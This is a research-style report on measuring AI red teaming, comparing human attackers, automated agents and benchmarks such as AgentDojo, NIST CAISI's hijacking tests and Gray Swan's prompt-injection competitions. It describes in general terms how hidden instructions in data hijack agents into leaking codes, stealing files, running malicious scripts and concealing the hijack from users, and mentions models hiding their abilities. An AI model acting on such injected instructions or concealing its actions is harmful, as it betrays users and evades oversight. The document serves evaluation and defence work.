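Most of these examples compare models or attacks. Comparing a benchmark, a human team and an agent is harder because they differ in nearly everything that defines a success rate.

| What to hold equal | How the tools tend to differ |
|---|---|
| Target | The developer may update the model or its filters between exercises |
| Goals | Designers choose a benchmark's goals in advance, while people may drift towards easy ones |
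| Success criteria | Annotators may judge people's findings, and a language model the agent's |
| Judge error | A judge tested on short benchmark answers may misread long conversations |
| Access and information | An agent may see logs or scores that a person at a chat window doesn't |
| Budget and stopping rule | People usually have a time limit, agents a limit on queries |
| Unit of counting | A rate may be per item, message, campaign or goal |
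| Skill and motivation | People range from novices to experts, and agents depend on their model and harness |

The budget is the most awkward of these. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that human exercises lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks, and some also limited message length or gave no points for long conversations. For agents, the limit was usually a number of prompts, iterations or queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, but may still find more failures per hour. It also warns against using the average entrant in an open competition to represent human skill, because many entrants are inexperienced or submit the same thing repeatedly.

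No budget is neutral, so the evaluator has to choose one that fits the decision. A company deciding how to spend $10,000 on testing should give each tool the same amount of money, including the cost of reviewing the findings. A government that wants to know what criminals could do should match the time, money and skill that criminals have. In both cases, it helps to report success at several budgets, because a single success rate can leave out differences such as speed, even when the comparison is direct. In Dreadnode's Crucible study, for example, automation had the higher success rate, but people and automation also differed in how long they took to solve a challenge.

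The phone company could run a reasonably fair comparison of human attackers and attacking agents. It could hide 40 account numbers behind 40 different obstacles in frozen copies of its own agent, give both groups the same access and budget, and record when each number leaked. A program could check the output for exact matches to the numbers, so judge error would hardly matter. A static benchmark could join the comparison only if its items were designed to extract the same 40 numbers. The result would apply to data leaks and would be little help in deciding which tool is better at finding insults in Thai.

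Even a perfectly designed comparison can miss a real difference by chance. Kaur calculates that a benchmark of 520 prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference between true failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. For an 80% chance, each model would need about 3,679 prompts. The same 520 prompts can still put a useful upper limit on one model's failure rate, so evaluators can often make a sound claim about one system even when they can't rank two.

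A higher success rate may not even make a tool more useful. Kaur gives the example of a tool that breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. Suppose a second tool has the same ASR on unsafe systems but breaks only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign with the second tool is stronger evidence of safety than five failed campaigns with the first.

### When a rough comparison is enough

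Chouldechova and colleagues show serious errors in well-known studies but don't estimate how common such errors are. Their examples come mostly from research on older models such as Llama 2. *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, held that ASRs generally shouldn't be compared across time, settings or systems. The later paper is more useful because it states when they can be.

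It also limits the scope of its criticism. Much red teaming aims to show that a failure exists, or to find one that nobody had thought of, and this need not involve measurement. When the phone company's tester got account details by asking about a dead relative, the company had a fault to fix, whatever the tester's success rate. The criticism does apply if someone uses that result to claim that people are better than agents at finding faults.

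Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, accepts most of the criticism but still has to choose methods. It keeps a database of over 400 papers and says it regularly can't reproduce an ASR without reconstructing details the paper left out. It advises treating published ASRs as "directional, not comparable", and asking about the number of tries, the stopping rule, the judge and the result with no attack. It also recommends reporting the cost per success, since a method that stops at its first success may be much cheaper than one with the same ASR that uses every try.

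This is sensible when the decision is easy to reverse, such as which of two tools to try first, or when the gap is too large for the likely errors to explain. Suppose the reported rates are 11% and 80%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and has a false-positive rate somewhere between 2% and 15%. No errors in that range would change the order. Within the same range, though, rates of 11% and 23% could come from equally effective attacks.

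But "directional" is too generous if the tools had different numbers of tries. An attack that succeeds on 11% of tries at every goal would reach 95% in 25 tries, so even a gap between 11% and 80% could rank the tools in the wrong order. A team choosing a tool to try next week can accept that risk, because it will soon see results on its own system. A developer that cites a lower ASR as a reason to release a model needs matched conditions and a judge whose errors it has measured on both sides of the comparison.

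## Whether humans or automated attackers find more failures

Four studies from 2024 and 2025 compared human and automated attackers on the same AI systems. Automated attackers did better in two of them, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Humans did better in the other two, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) and *The Attacker Moves Second*. The results depend heavily on how much effort each side could put in and on what the researchers counted as a success.

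| Study | Unit of analysis | Human effort | Automated effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | One user on one challenge | Whatever the user chose | Whatever the user chose | Automation 69.5%, manual 47.6% |
| *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* | A distinct, validated failure | Three experts, with the same number of queries | Up to 1,000 prompts | Automation 47, experts 12 |
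| Li and colleagues | One harmful request | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Six attacks, one message each per conversation | People ahead by 19.6 to 65.4 points |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | One attack scenario | Hundreds of competitors | One search of up to 800 queries | People 100%, automation 69% |

### The Crucible study

Dreadnode, the security firm whose agent attacked Llama 4 Scout, also runs Crucible, a free website of hacking challenges built around language models. Many challenges require the user to extract a secret from a model. Users can type into a chat window or send messages from a program. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Only 2% of attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried.

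Crucible didn't record whether users were typing or running a program, so the researchers had to infer it. They first grouped each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They labelled the clear cases by simple rules, counting a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. To find less obvious cases, they used a statistical classifier with features such as how regularly the requests arrived. They then used Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o to review the suspicious sessions. The two models' results differed quite often, with GPT-4o flagging 881 sessions and Claude 580. The final dataset has 868 automated sessions out of 19,823, though the researchers think some of the 868 probably came from people typing at a regular pace.

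The success rates are for pairs of one user and one challenge. The user automated at least one session in 347 pairs, and 69.5% of those pairs ended in a solution, compared with 47.6% of the purely manual pairs. But 187 of the 347 also included manual sessions, and a solved mixed pair counts as a success for automation even if the user found the answer by hand. The success rate was 76.9% for pairs that used only automation and 63.1% for mixed pairs.

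The labels also partly measure persistence. Someone who typed three messages and left counts as a manual failure, while a session is unlikely to look automated unless it has a fair number of attempts. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 8.0 attempts per manual session and 472.5 per automated one. The second figure must be wrong, because at that average the 868 automated sessions would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice as many as the whole dataset. An average of 72.5 would fit the total almost exactly. Even with that correction, the average automated session had about nine times as many attempts as the average manual one.

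Users also chose whether to automate, and those who write attack scripts are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor. Selection can also make automation look less effective, because a user who solves a puzzle in two minutes has no reason to write a script. The researchers add that users are more likely to automate hard challenges, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by the number of users who automated that challenge gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate. The remaining explanations are that automation helps and that more skilled and persistent users choose it. To separate them, an organiser would have to randomly assign who may use a script.

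Automation had a higher success rate than manual attacks on 25 of the 30 challenges. The gap was especially large on a challenge to make an AI agent run forbidden system commands, where the success rate was 75% with automation and 8% without it. Manual users did better on a challenge involving a protected database, with a success rate of 41% compared with 25% for automation. Only about four users automated each of these two challenges, so one different result would have changed the automated rate by about 25 points.

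Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic exploration and that people are often faster at creative puzzles, by a factor of 5.2. Their figures support this only weakly. The median solution took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, a ratio of nearly eight rather than 5.2. They also report that people were typically 13 minutes faster on systematic exploration, which they say suits automation, and that automation was 12 minutes faster on challenges that connected the model to other software. One of their examples compares solving times on a challenge that nobody solved by hand, according to their results.

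All of the researchers worked at Dreadnode, which has a commercial interest in automated red teaming, though they describe the selection problems openly. Even without those problems, the study would mainly compare people who used scripts with people who didn't, on models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a current AI agent can replace a red teamer.

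### One message against many

People still cite the 2024 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that human attackers are better than automated ones, though it is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers, nearly all from the data company Scale AI, tested four defences on a small Llama 3 model, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. An experienced red teamer had up to 30 minutes for each request. If the attempt succeeded only partly, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. GPT-4o made a final check.

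The team also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. People succeeded more often than all six combined, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points depending on the defence. On the fourth defence, people succeeded 70.4% of the time. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly.

The automated attacks got only one message per conversation, while people could continue for as long as they had time. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one message. The study therefore shows that defences that stop single-message attacks can fail in a longer conversation. It doesn't show that the attacker has to be a person, since agents can now hold longer conversations too. Two of the automated attacks also had access to the model's internal workings, which people did not, and the human attacks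 cost orders of magnitude more. Li and colleagues say their results don't establish that human red teaming is superior. Scale AI had a commercial interest in human red teaming, since it carried out red teaming for clients.

### A crowd against one search

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares humans and automated attackers more closely, using 29 scenarios that both attacked. Each scenario paired a model with a defence against prompt injection, and the attacker had to hide instructions in content that an AI agent would read. The automated attack was a scripted search in which a language model proposed changes to earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800 queries. The human attackers entered an online competition with more than 500 participants, which offered a first prize of $8,000 and $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge.

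At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 of the 29 (69%). The human figure combines the results of many entrants, so a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The search ran only once on each scenario, and the researchers believe that several independent runs would have done significantly better.

The gap is much smaller when the search is compared with individual people. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people divided their effort unevenly between scenarios. Entrants also saw made-up names for the models and didn't know that a defence might be present, while the search received the confidence scores of any defence that produced them.

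The unit of analysis makes an even larger difference. Counted by submission, success rates against the defended models in the competition ranged from 0.0% to 43.7%, so quoting only the low end could make the same competitors look ineffective. On one model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% succeeded with it. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, or the people attacking the defended version may have been better or more experienced by then.

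The competition is good evidence that a large, motivated crowd can find attacks that one automated search misses. It is much weaker evidence about whether to hire a few testers or spend a similar amount on automation, which is the choice most companies face.

### Equal numbers of queries

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming* is the only one of the four studies with matched budgets. Three AI safety experts and a scripted search tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with the same number of queries. The search found 47 distinct failures and the experts found 12. An older automated method found 23, and a set of ready-made attack templates found 18. The search also found more failures than the experts in each of six categories, including data leaks, misuse of tools and the model hiding its abilities.

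Equal numbers of queries should, if anything, favour people, since they can think for longer about each one. But typing 1,000 prompts at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, and a fair comparison would have to give the experts enough time to use their whole allowance. Equal numbers of queries also don't mean equal costs. The people who ran the comparison had designed the winning search and chosen the categories it aimed to cover. The result is a good reason to expect automation to win when the categories are known in advance, but an independent team should repeat the comparison.

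Instructions may also favour either human or automated attackers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* compared 38 human exercises with 190 automated methods. Instructions for agents often assert that no ethical limits apply, while instructions for people frequently list things they must not do. The researchers rewrote instructions from five human exercises and gave them to a single attacking model, which made 22,500 attacks on five targets. Instructions with examples were associated with higher success rates, and instructions that defined the harm explicitly were associated with lower ones. The experiment doesn't show that people respond in the same way, but if one group gets examples and the other gets definitions, a difference in results may be due mostly to the instructions.

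Chance also affects the comparison, especially when each side has only one run. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an automated search on GPT-4o-mini five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. One version of the search produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings. A human team with ten findings would have had fewer than the first run but more than each of the other four. Most of the findings in the study were false alarms. Human teams' results presumably vary as well, but few organisers can afford five teams to measure how much.

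For ordinary hacking, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) recommends running each combination of attacking model and target at least 30 times and counting the model's refusals separately from failures of the service that runs it. Otherwise, an overloaded server could make agents seem less effective than human attackers.

### Comparisons that nobody ran

Bhatt and colleagues list manual red teaming beside their own methods, but they didn't ask anyone to attack their system by hand. They took the human figures, 10 to 20 findings and one or two real attacks after hours or days of work, from what they call typical outcomes in the security literature, and they say so next to the figures. Their own best run found six real attacks in under three minutes.

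They disclosed this, but the figures can't show that their search does better than people. The human testers attacked other systems, probably with different definitions of a finding, and might have found GPT-4o-mini harder or easier to attack. Before relying on a human baseline, a reader should find out who the testers were, which system they attacked and how long they had.

Some of the better evidence on current agents comes from attacks on ordinary computer systems. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested an agent called ARTEMIS and human professionals on the same live network. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the network had about 8,000 machines, and ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour and another $59, while a human tester costs about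 $60 an hour.

When the best professionals found a weakness, they were more likely than ARTEMIS to use it to get further into the system. ARTEMIS tended to report it immediately and move on, and in one case it missed a more serious flaw in the same product. Even so, ARTEMIS's overall performance makes it hard to assume that skilled people will always beat an agent at a technical search with a clear goal, such as finding a way into a server. The result may not apply to a different kind of task, such as noticing that a chatbot has insulted someone.

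### Counting the failures that both sides found

All of these comparisons use the total number of failures found, but someone who already has one tool needs to know how many new failures a second would add. If people find 40 failures and an agent finds 30, the agent adds 20 when ten appear on both lists, but only two when 28 do.

How much the experts added in the matched comparison therefore depends on how many of their 12 failures were also among the search's 47. If all 12 were, the experts added nothing. If none were, leaving out the experts would have missed 12 of 59 failures, or about a fifth. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people broke all 29 scenarios, including the 20 that the search broke. The search therefore added no new scenarios, though it didn't need a crowd or a prize fund.

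Counting successful attacks can also hide a lack of variety. Bhatt and colleagues increased the number of separate automated searches to 100, and the number of successful attacks rose from 10 to 54, but the number of attack types stopped rising at four, after about 20 searches. When the researchers in the matched comparison stopped requiring their search to cover every category, it still found 44 failures, three fewer than before, but in two categories instead of six.

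The method for estimating how many failures two human teams have both missed, known as capture-recapture, works for people and agents too:

estimated total = (failures found by people × failures found by agents) ÷ failures found by both

With 40, 30 and ten, the estimate is 120, so 60 failures would still be undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that the agent is just as likely to find a failure that people found as one they missed. That assumption can be wrong in two ways.

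People and agents may both favour the same easy failures, as two human teams tend to. Suppose a system has 20 easy failures and 80 hard ones, and that people and agents each find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each finds 24 failures, with about 14 in common. The formula then gives a total of roughly 42 instead of 100. Since the two searches together have found about 34 different failures, an evaluator would wrongly conclude that the work was nearly done.

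People and agents may also specialise in different kinds of failure. For example, a system might have 50 failures that depend on local culture and 50 that depend on odd formatting. If people find 60% of the cultural failures and 10% of the formatting failures, and agents do the reverse, each side finds 35 but they have only six in common. The formula then gives an estimate of about 204, roughly twice the true total. This second error is more likely here than with two similar human teams, because people and agents differ more in their strengths. Both errors can occur in the same test, so an evaluator usually can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

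With only ten shared failures, the estimate is uncertain even if the searches are independent, with a standard 95% range of about 70 to 160. The evaluator also has to decide when two transcripts show the same failure. If a stricter reviewer accepted only five of the ten matches, the estimate would double to 240. The method also can't count failures that neither side could find, such as those in a language neither side tested. The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning that many failures remain than as a reason to stop testing.

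### Using people and automation together

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think of promising attacks and then use automation to try variations. This is plausible, but the Crucible figures don't show that it works best. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of challenges, compared with 76.9% for users who only automated. This difference doesn't show that combining them is worse, since many users may have switched methods because their first one had failed.

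Pairing a person with an AI system doesn't guarantee a better attacker either. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that the human participants often held the collaboration back because they wrote poor prompts and lacked technical knowledge. The tasks were ordinary security puzzles, but a company that gives its testers an AI assistant could have the same problem.

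The evidence better supports having people and agents search separately first and then exchange results. Separate searches preserve any differences between the two. If the agent starts with the testers' notes, it will probably find more of the failures they already found, and the evaluator can no longer use the overlap to estimate what both missed.

The human testers and the AI attacker can then work on each other's findings. The phone company could have its AI attacker vary the human testers' conversation about a dead relative, changing the relationship, language and length. That would show whether the flaw concerns bereavement, long conversations or something broader. The human testers could take the attacker's combinations of chat and email and look for simpler versions that a customer might come across by accident.

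The company should then decide where to spend more based on what each method has found recently rather than its total. In the matched comparison, doubling the search's limit to 2,000 prompts raised its count only from 47 to 49. If the last $5,000 of agent time found one new flaw and the last $5,000 of human testing found three, the next $5,000 should probably go to human testing, even if the agent has found far more overall.

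## Whether a good benchmark score predicts resistance to an adapting attacker

When the phone company chooses a model for its customer-service agent, it may have little information except published benchmark scores. Scores from a fixed set of attacks can understate how vulnerable every model is to an attacker who studies it and tries again, which matters most when the company is deciding whether to deploy an agent at all. They can also rank the models in the wrong order, which could lead the company to buy the more vulnerable model.

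Hijacking and data leakage are good test cases for this question because a program can check whether an agent sent an email or moved money. Several teams have also tested the same models against both existing and newly developed attacks.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each test gives the agent a user task, such as paying a bill, and tools for reading and changing the simulated data. The tester inserts the attacker's text somewhere in that data, for example in the bill. An injection task defines the attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send a security code to an outside address.

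The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Combining every injection task with every user task in the same setting produced 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

AgentDojo scores usefulness and security separately:

- benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
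- utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- the targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved

Separate scores help distinguish a safe agent from an incompetent one. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because less capable ones often couldn't finish the attacker's task even after they started following the hidden instructions.

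AgentDojo also lets evaluators give the agent the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests, to check which ones it can do. Suppose a weak agent completes 40% of them when a user asks and 20% when an attacker does, while a strong agent completes 90% and 27%. The strong agent has the higher attack success rate, but it resisted the attack on 70% of the tasks it could do, compared with 50% for the weak agent.

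After an attack, a program inspects the simulated data to decide whether the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and his co-authors chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

The AgentDojo paper also warned against relying on the attacks supplied with the benchmark. A defence against any particular attack is easy to build, so the software lets testers add new ones. In 2024, the supplied attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% once a detector screened the data. Those figures depend on the attacks as much as on the agents, so an AgentDojo score is hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the tester used.

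### The NIST tests of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much the choice of attack matters. CAISI staff spent several days fixing bugs in AgentDojo and adding injection tasks, including the theft of all a user's cloud files. They then tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks.

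The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held back, so the attacks couldn't have been tailored to those tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

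In a separate experiment, CAISI took five injection tasks and repeated each attack 25 times.

| Test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Office tasks, strongest existing attack | 11% |
| Office tasks, strongest new attack | 81% |
| Five selected injection tasks, one try | 57% |
| The same five, 25 tries | 80% |

The last two rates come from a different set of tasks, so they don't belong to the same series as the earlier ones. The 80% rate implies that some attacks almost never worked, even with 25 tries.

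The 57% average also combined very different harms, counting sending a harmless email the same as stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. CAISI found that the theft succeeded comparatively rarely, while getting the agent to run a malicious script succeeded often and could enable further attacks. A company would learn more from the rate for each harm it cares about than from the average.

CAISI's result is strong evidence that a fixed score can understate the risk. It provides no evidence about how models rank against an adapting attacker, because the red team developed attacks against only one model. The earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was considerably weaker against known attacks and might have done even worse against new ones.

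### From a competition to a benchmark

Testing whether rankings hold requires adapting attacks to many models. Gray Swan, a company that organises red-teaming competitions, did this in a competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Participants succeeded repeatedly against every model.

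Some attacks addressed the agent directly, while others hid instructions in data it read. The average success rate, calculated by user session, was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for hidden instructions. For leaks of confidential data, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%. A chatbot benchmark that sends only direct requests would miss the more successful type of attack.

The researchers then turned the results into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. They chose up to five good attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and ran them against 19 models. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which nobody had attacked in the competition.

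In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the competition, Zou argues that static benchmarks create a false sense of security because their attacks don't adapt. ART's attacks don't adapt either once they are in the benchmark, but its scores could hardly give anyone a false sense of security. The important factors are how people found the attacks and how long ago. ART's developers keep its leaderboard private and plan to update it through new competitions.

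A hard benchmark can still be bad at ranking models. If nearly every model fails nearly every scenario within ten attacks, their scores will be almost the same, and failure rates after a single attack are more useful for comparing them.

### What happened when Gray Swan replayed the attacks

A later competition allows a direct comparison of live and replayed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Gray Swan ran the competition with CAISI, UK AISI and several AI developers, and gave the models random names so that participants wouldn't favour or avoid particular developers.

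Participants had to hijack the agent and, in most scenarios, keep its final reply from revealing what had happened. Concealment matters if a user might notice and intervene, but the phone company would count a leaked account number as a failure whether or not the agent concealed it. The most robust models carried out the harmful action in about 1% to 3% of submitted attacks, and often failed to conceal it. Participants could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually wouldn't have this information.

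Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then selected 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and replayed them against all 13 models. They skipped scenarios that needed image support when testing models without it.

The order was broadly the same. Claude models remained the most robust, followed by Grok 4 and the GPT models, while open-weight models and Amazon's Nova models were generally more vulnerable. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin but had a lower replay rate (45%) than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). Most of the replayed attacks had been developed against other models, so one possible explanation is that Gemini was unusually weak against people who adapted to it, but less unusual against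 attacks developed elsewhere.

How attacks transferred between models helps explain why most of the ranking stayed the same. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. The attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. If attacks that beat strong models usually beat weak ones, but not the reverse, almost any reasonable mixture of attacks will produce a similar ranking.

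The mix of attacks still affects the scores. Most of the replayed attacks came from less robust models, so the set contained many that a strong model would easily resist. It also included attacks that people had developed against the model being tested. Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the replays, or about 67. At least half of the 44 attacks developed against it worked again, making up roughly a third or more of its failures. Without those 44 attacks, its failure rate would have been at most about 1.7%.

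A model added after the competition has an advantage, because none of the replayed attacks were developed against it. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, failed only 16% of the replays. This advantage could explain part of its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not all of it. At most 369 of the attacks were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro again, it would have failed about 36% of the remaining attacks, compared with at most 19% for Gemini 3 Pro.

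### One model, six rates

Opus 4.5 was also tested on a separate Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates for one, ten and 100 attempts. These rates and the competition results show how widely the figures for a single model can vary.

| What the rate measures for Claude Opus 4.5 | Rate |
|---|---|
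| Successful attempts in the 2026 study's competition | 0.5% |
| Successful replays of the 2,679 selected attacks | 2.5% |
| Success of one strong attack on the separate benchmark | 4.7% |
| Success within ten attempts on that benchmark | 33.6% |
| Competition scenarios in which anyone succeeded | 35.1% |
| Success within 100 attempts on that benchmark | 63% |

The 0.5% and 63% figures are both true, so a developer could advertise the first while a critic quotes the second. Yet Opus 4.5 did better than its main rivals in both the benchmark and the competition. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates of up to 92%.

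These results also add to the doubts about Li, Fung and colleagues' finding that Opus 4.6, the next version, failed every time on AgentDojo. A complete reversal would be surprising, even though a new version can be worse than an old one. CAISI had also already found bugs in AgentDojo's original scenarios.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Developers publish their own results, but often from different tests. VentureBeat compared what four of them disclosed in 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with ART, with Gray Swan's automated attack tool Shade, and with its own browser test of 129 environments. OpenAI used an internal test of connectors, the links between a model and other services. A buyer can't rank the two companies' models from these results. VentureBeat also reported that attacks hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31% of the time before its safeguards engaged, so it matters whether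 a score describes the model alone or the finished product.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, runs the same tests on models from many developers. Gray Swan collects attacks through its public competitions. By the launch, it had held 19 of them and paid over $1 million in prizes. It keeps the benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on the tracker's prompt-injection test, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

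The best rates look much lower than Opus 4.5's 33.6% within ten attempts a year earlier, but the tests may have used different attacks, so the gap isn't a measure of progress. A low score also doesn't mean that people can no longer break current models. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, and 0.3% of attempts on it still succeeded. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was again the easiest, at 11.4%. The competition wasn't limited to prompt injection, but it is some evidence that a model with a very bad score on a fixed benchmark also does badly against live attacks.

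Gray Swan has several commercial interests in these results. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company uses competition data to train Shade and Cygnal, a filter it sells to protect AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its customers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In May 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced $40 million in new investment. Worry about attacks benefits a firm that sells protection against them, but such a firm might also hesitate to embarrass a large customer.

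Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls their findings. It developed 12 other benchmarks with Nvidia, yet Nvidia's model had the worst prompt-injection result, so the published ranking doesn't appear to favour Gray Swan's partners. But outsiders can't check whether the private items include attacks that favour one developer.

After the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. This helps them fix the flaws, but if a later benchmark reused the same attacks, those developers would have an advantage over companies that hadn't taken part. Regularly collecting new attacks would reduce the problem. Gray Swan's relaunched contest offers $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

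### Automated attacks on the same tests

Agents and scripts can refresh a benchmark more cheaply than human competitions can. The 2025 competition paid about $2.80 in prizes per successful attack, and the competition in the 2026 study paid about $4.60. *AutoRedClaw*, the system that generates attacks on persistent assistants such as OpenClaw, reports a cost of less than $0.10 per successful case. These prices aren't directly comparable, because participants had to beat many different models while the automated system could choose its own scenarios.

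*AutoRedClaw* turned its generated attacks into a fixed benchmark of 330 cases. Attacks succeeded substantially more often on it than on AgentDojo and two other benchmarks. Most combinations of the seven harnesses and four frontier models tested failed more than half the cases, and the rest were noticeably less useful. The higher success rates partly reflect selection, since *AutoRedClaw* ran the generated cases to check that they worked. They still show that a reassuring score on an older benchmark may not apply to an agent with long-term memory and a file of standing instructions, neither of which AgentDojo was designed to test.

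In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) kept AgentDojo's tasks and changed only the attack. Their system, TrajRed, measures how far each attempt moves the agent towards the attacker's goal, so it can learn from failed attempts. On the Slack tasks, TrajRed succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best earlier automated method.

A defence built from TrajRed's successful attacks reduced TrajRed's own success rate to 0.0%. That is a strong result against known attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* found that people and automated searches, once they adapted their attacks, could break defences that had scored similarly well.

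The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of a successful attack, which avoids having to choose a number of attempts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find one jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. The estimate measures resistance to misuse, not hijacking, and depends on FAR.AI's own attack software. But a cost is easier to use in a threat model, because an evaluator can compare it with what a criminal might be willing to pay.

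### When the order can change

Scores on a fixed benchmark are least reliable for ranking models when one model's developer has prepared for the test. Suppose a benchmark has 90 simple attacks and ten difficult ones. A model trained to resist the simple attacks stops all of them but fails against eight of the difficult ones, for an attack success rate of 8%. Another model fails against 12 simple attacks and two difficult ones, for a rate of 14%. The trained model ranks higher, but an attacker who knew the difficult attacks would succeed against it more often. Training on published attacks can produce this pattern even if it is rare among other models.

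The ranking of models can also change when the real attack takes a different form from the benchmark's. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared how well 15 models resisted attacks in one message and in longer conversations. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% for single messages to 73.35% in conversations, while the rate against Nova Lite fell by 34.74 points. Nova Lite must therefore have been weaker than Gemini against single messages and stronger in conversations. Cisco sells AI security products and wasn't testing hijacking specifically, but the reversal is large enough to take seriously. Settings can matter too, since turning on reasoning lowered the rate against Grok 4.1 Fast in conversations by 44.83 points.

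A fixed test is more likely to rank models correctly by their resistance to an adapting attacker if its attacks came from people or agents who adapted to a wide range of models, if developers haven't seen the attacks, and if evaluators run them on every model through the same kind of access. Evaluators can improve the comparison by leaving out attacks developed against the model under test. They can also report results separately for attacks that beat the strongest models, because those attacks are closer to what a determined attacker would use.

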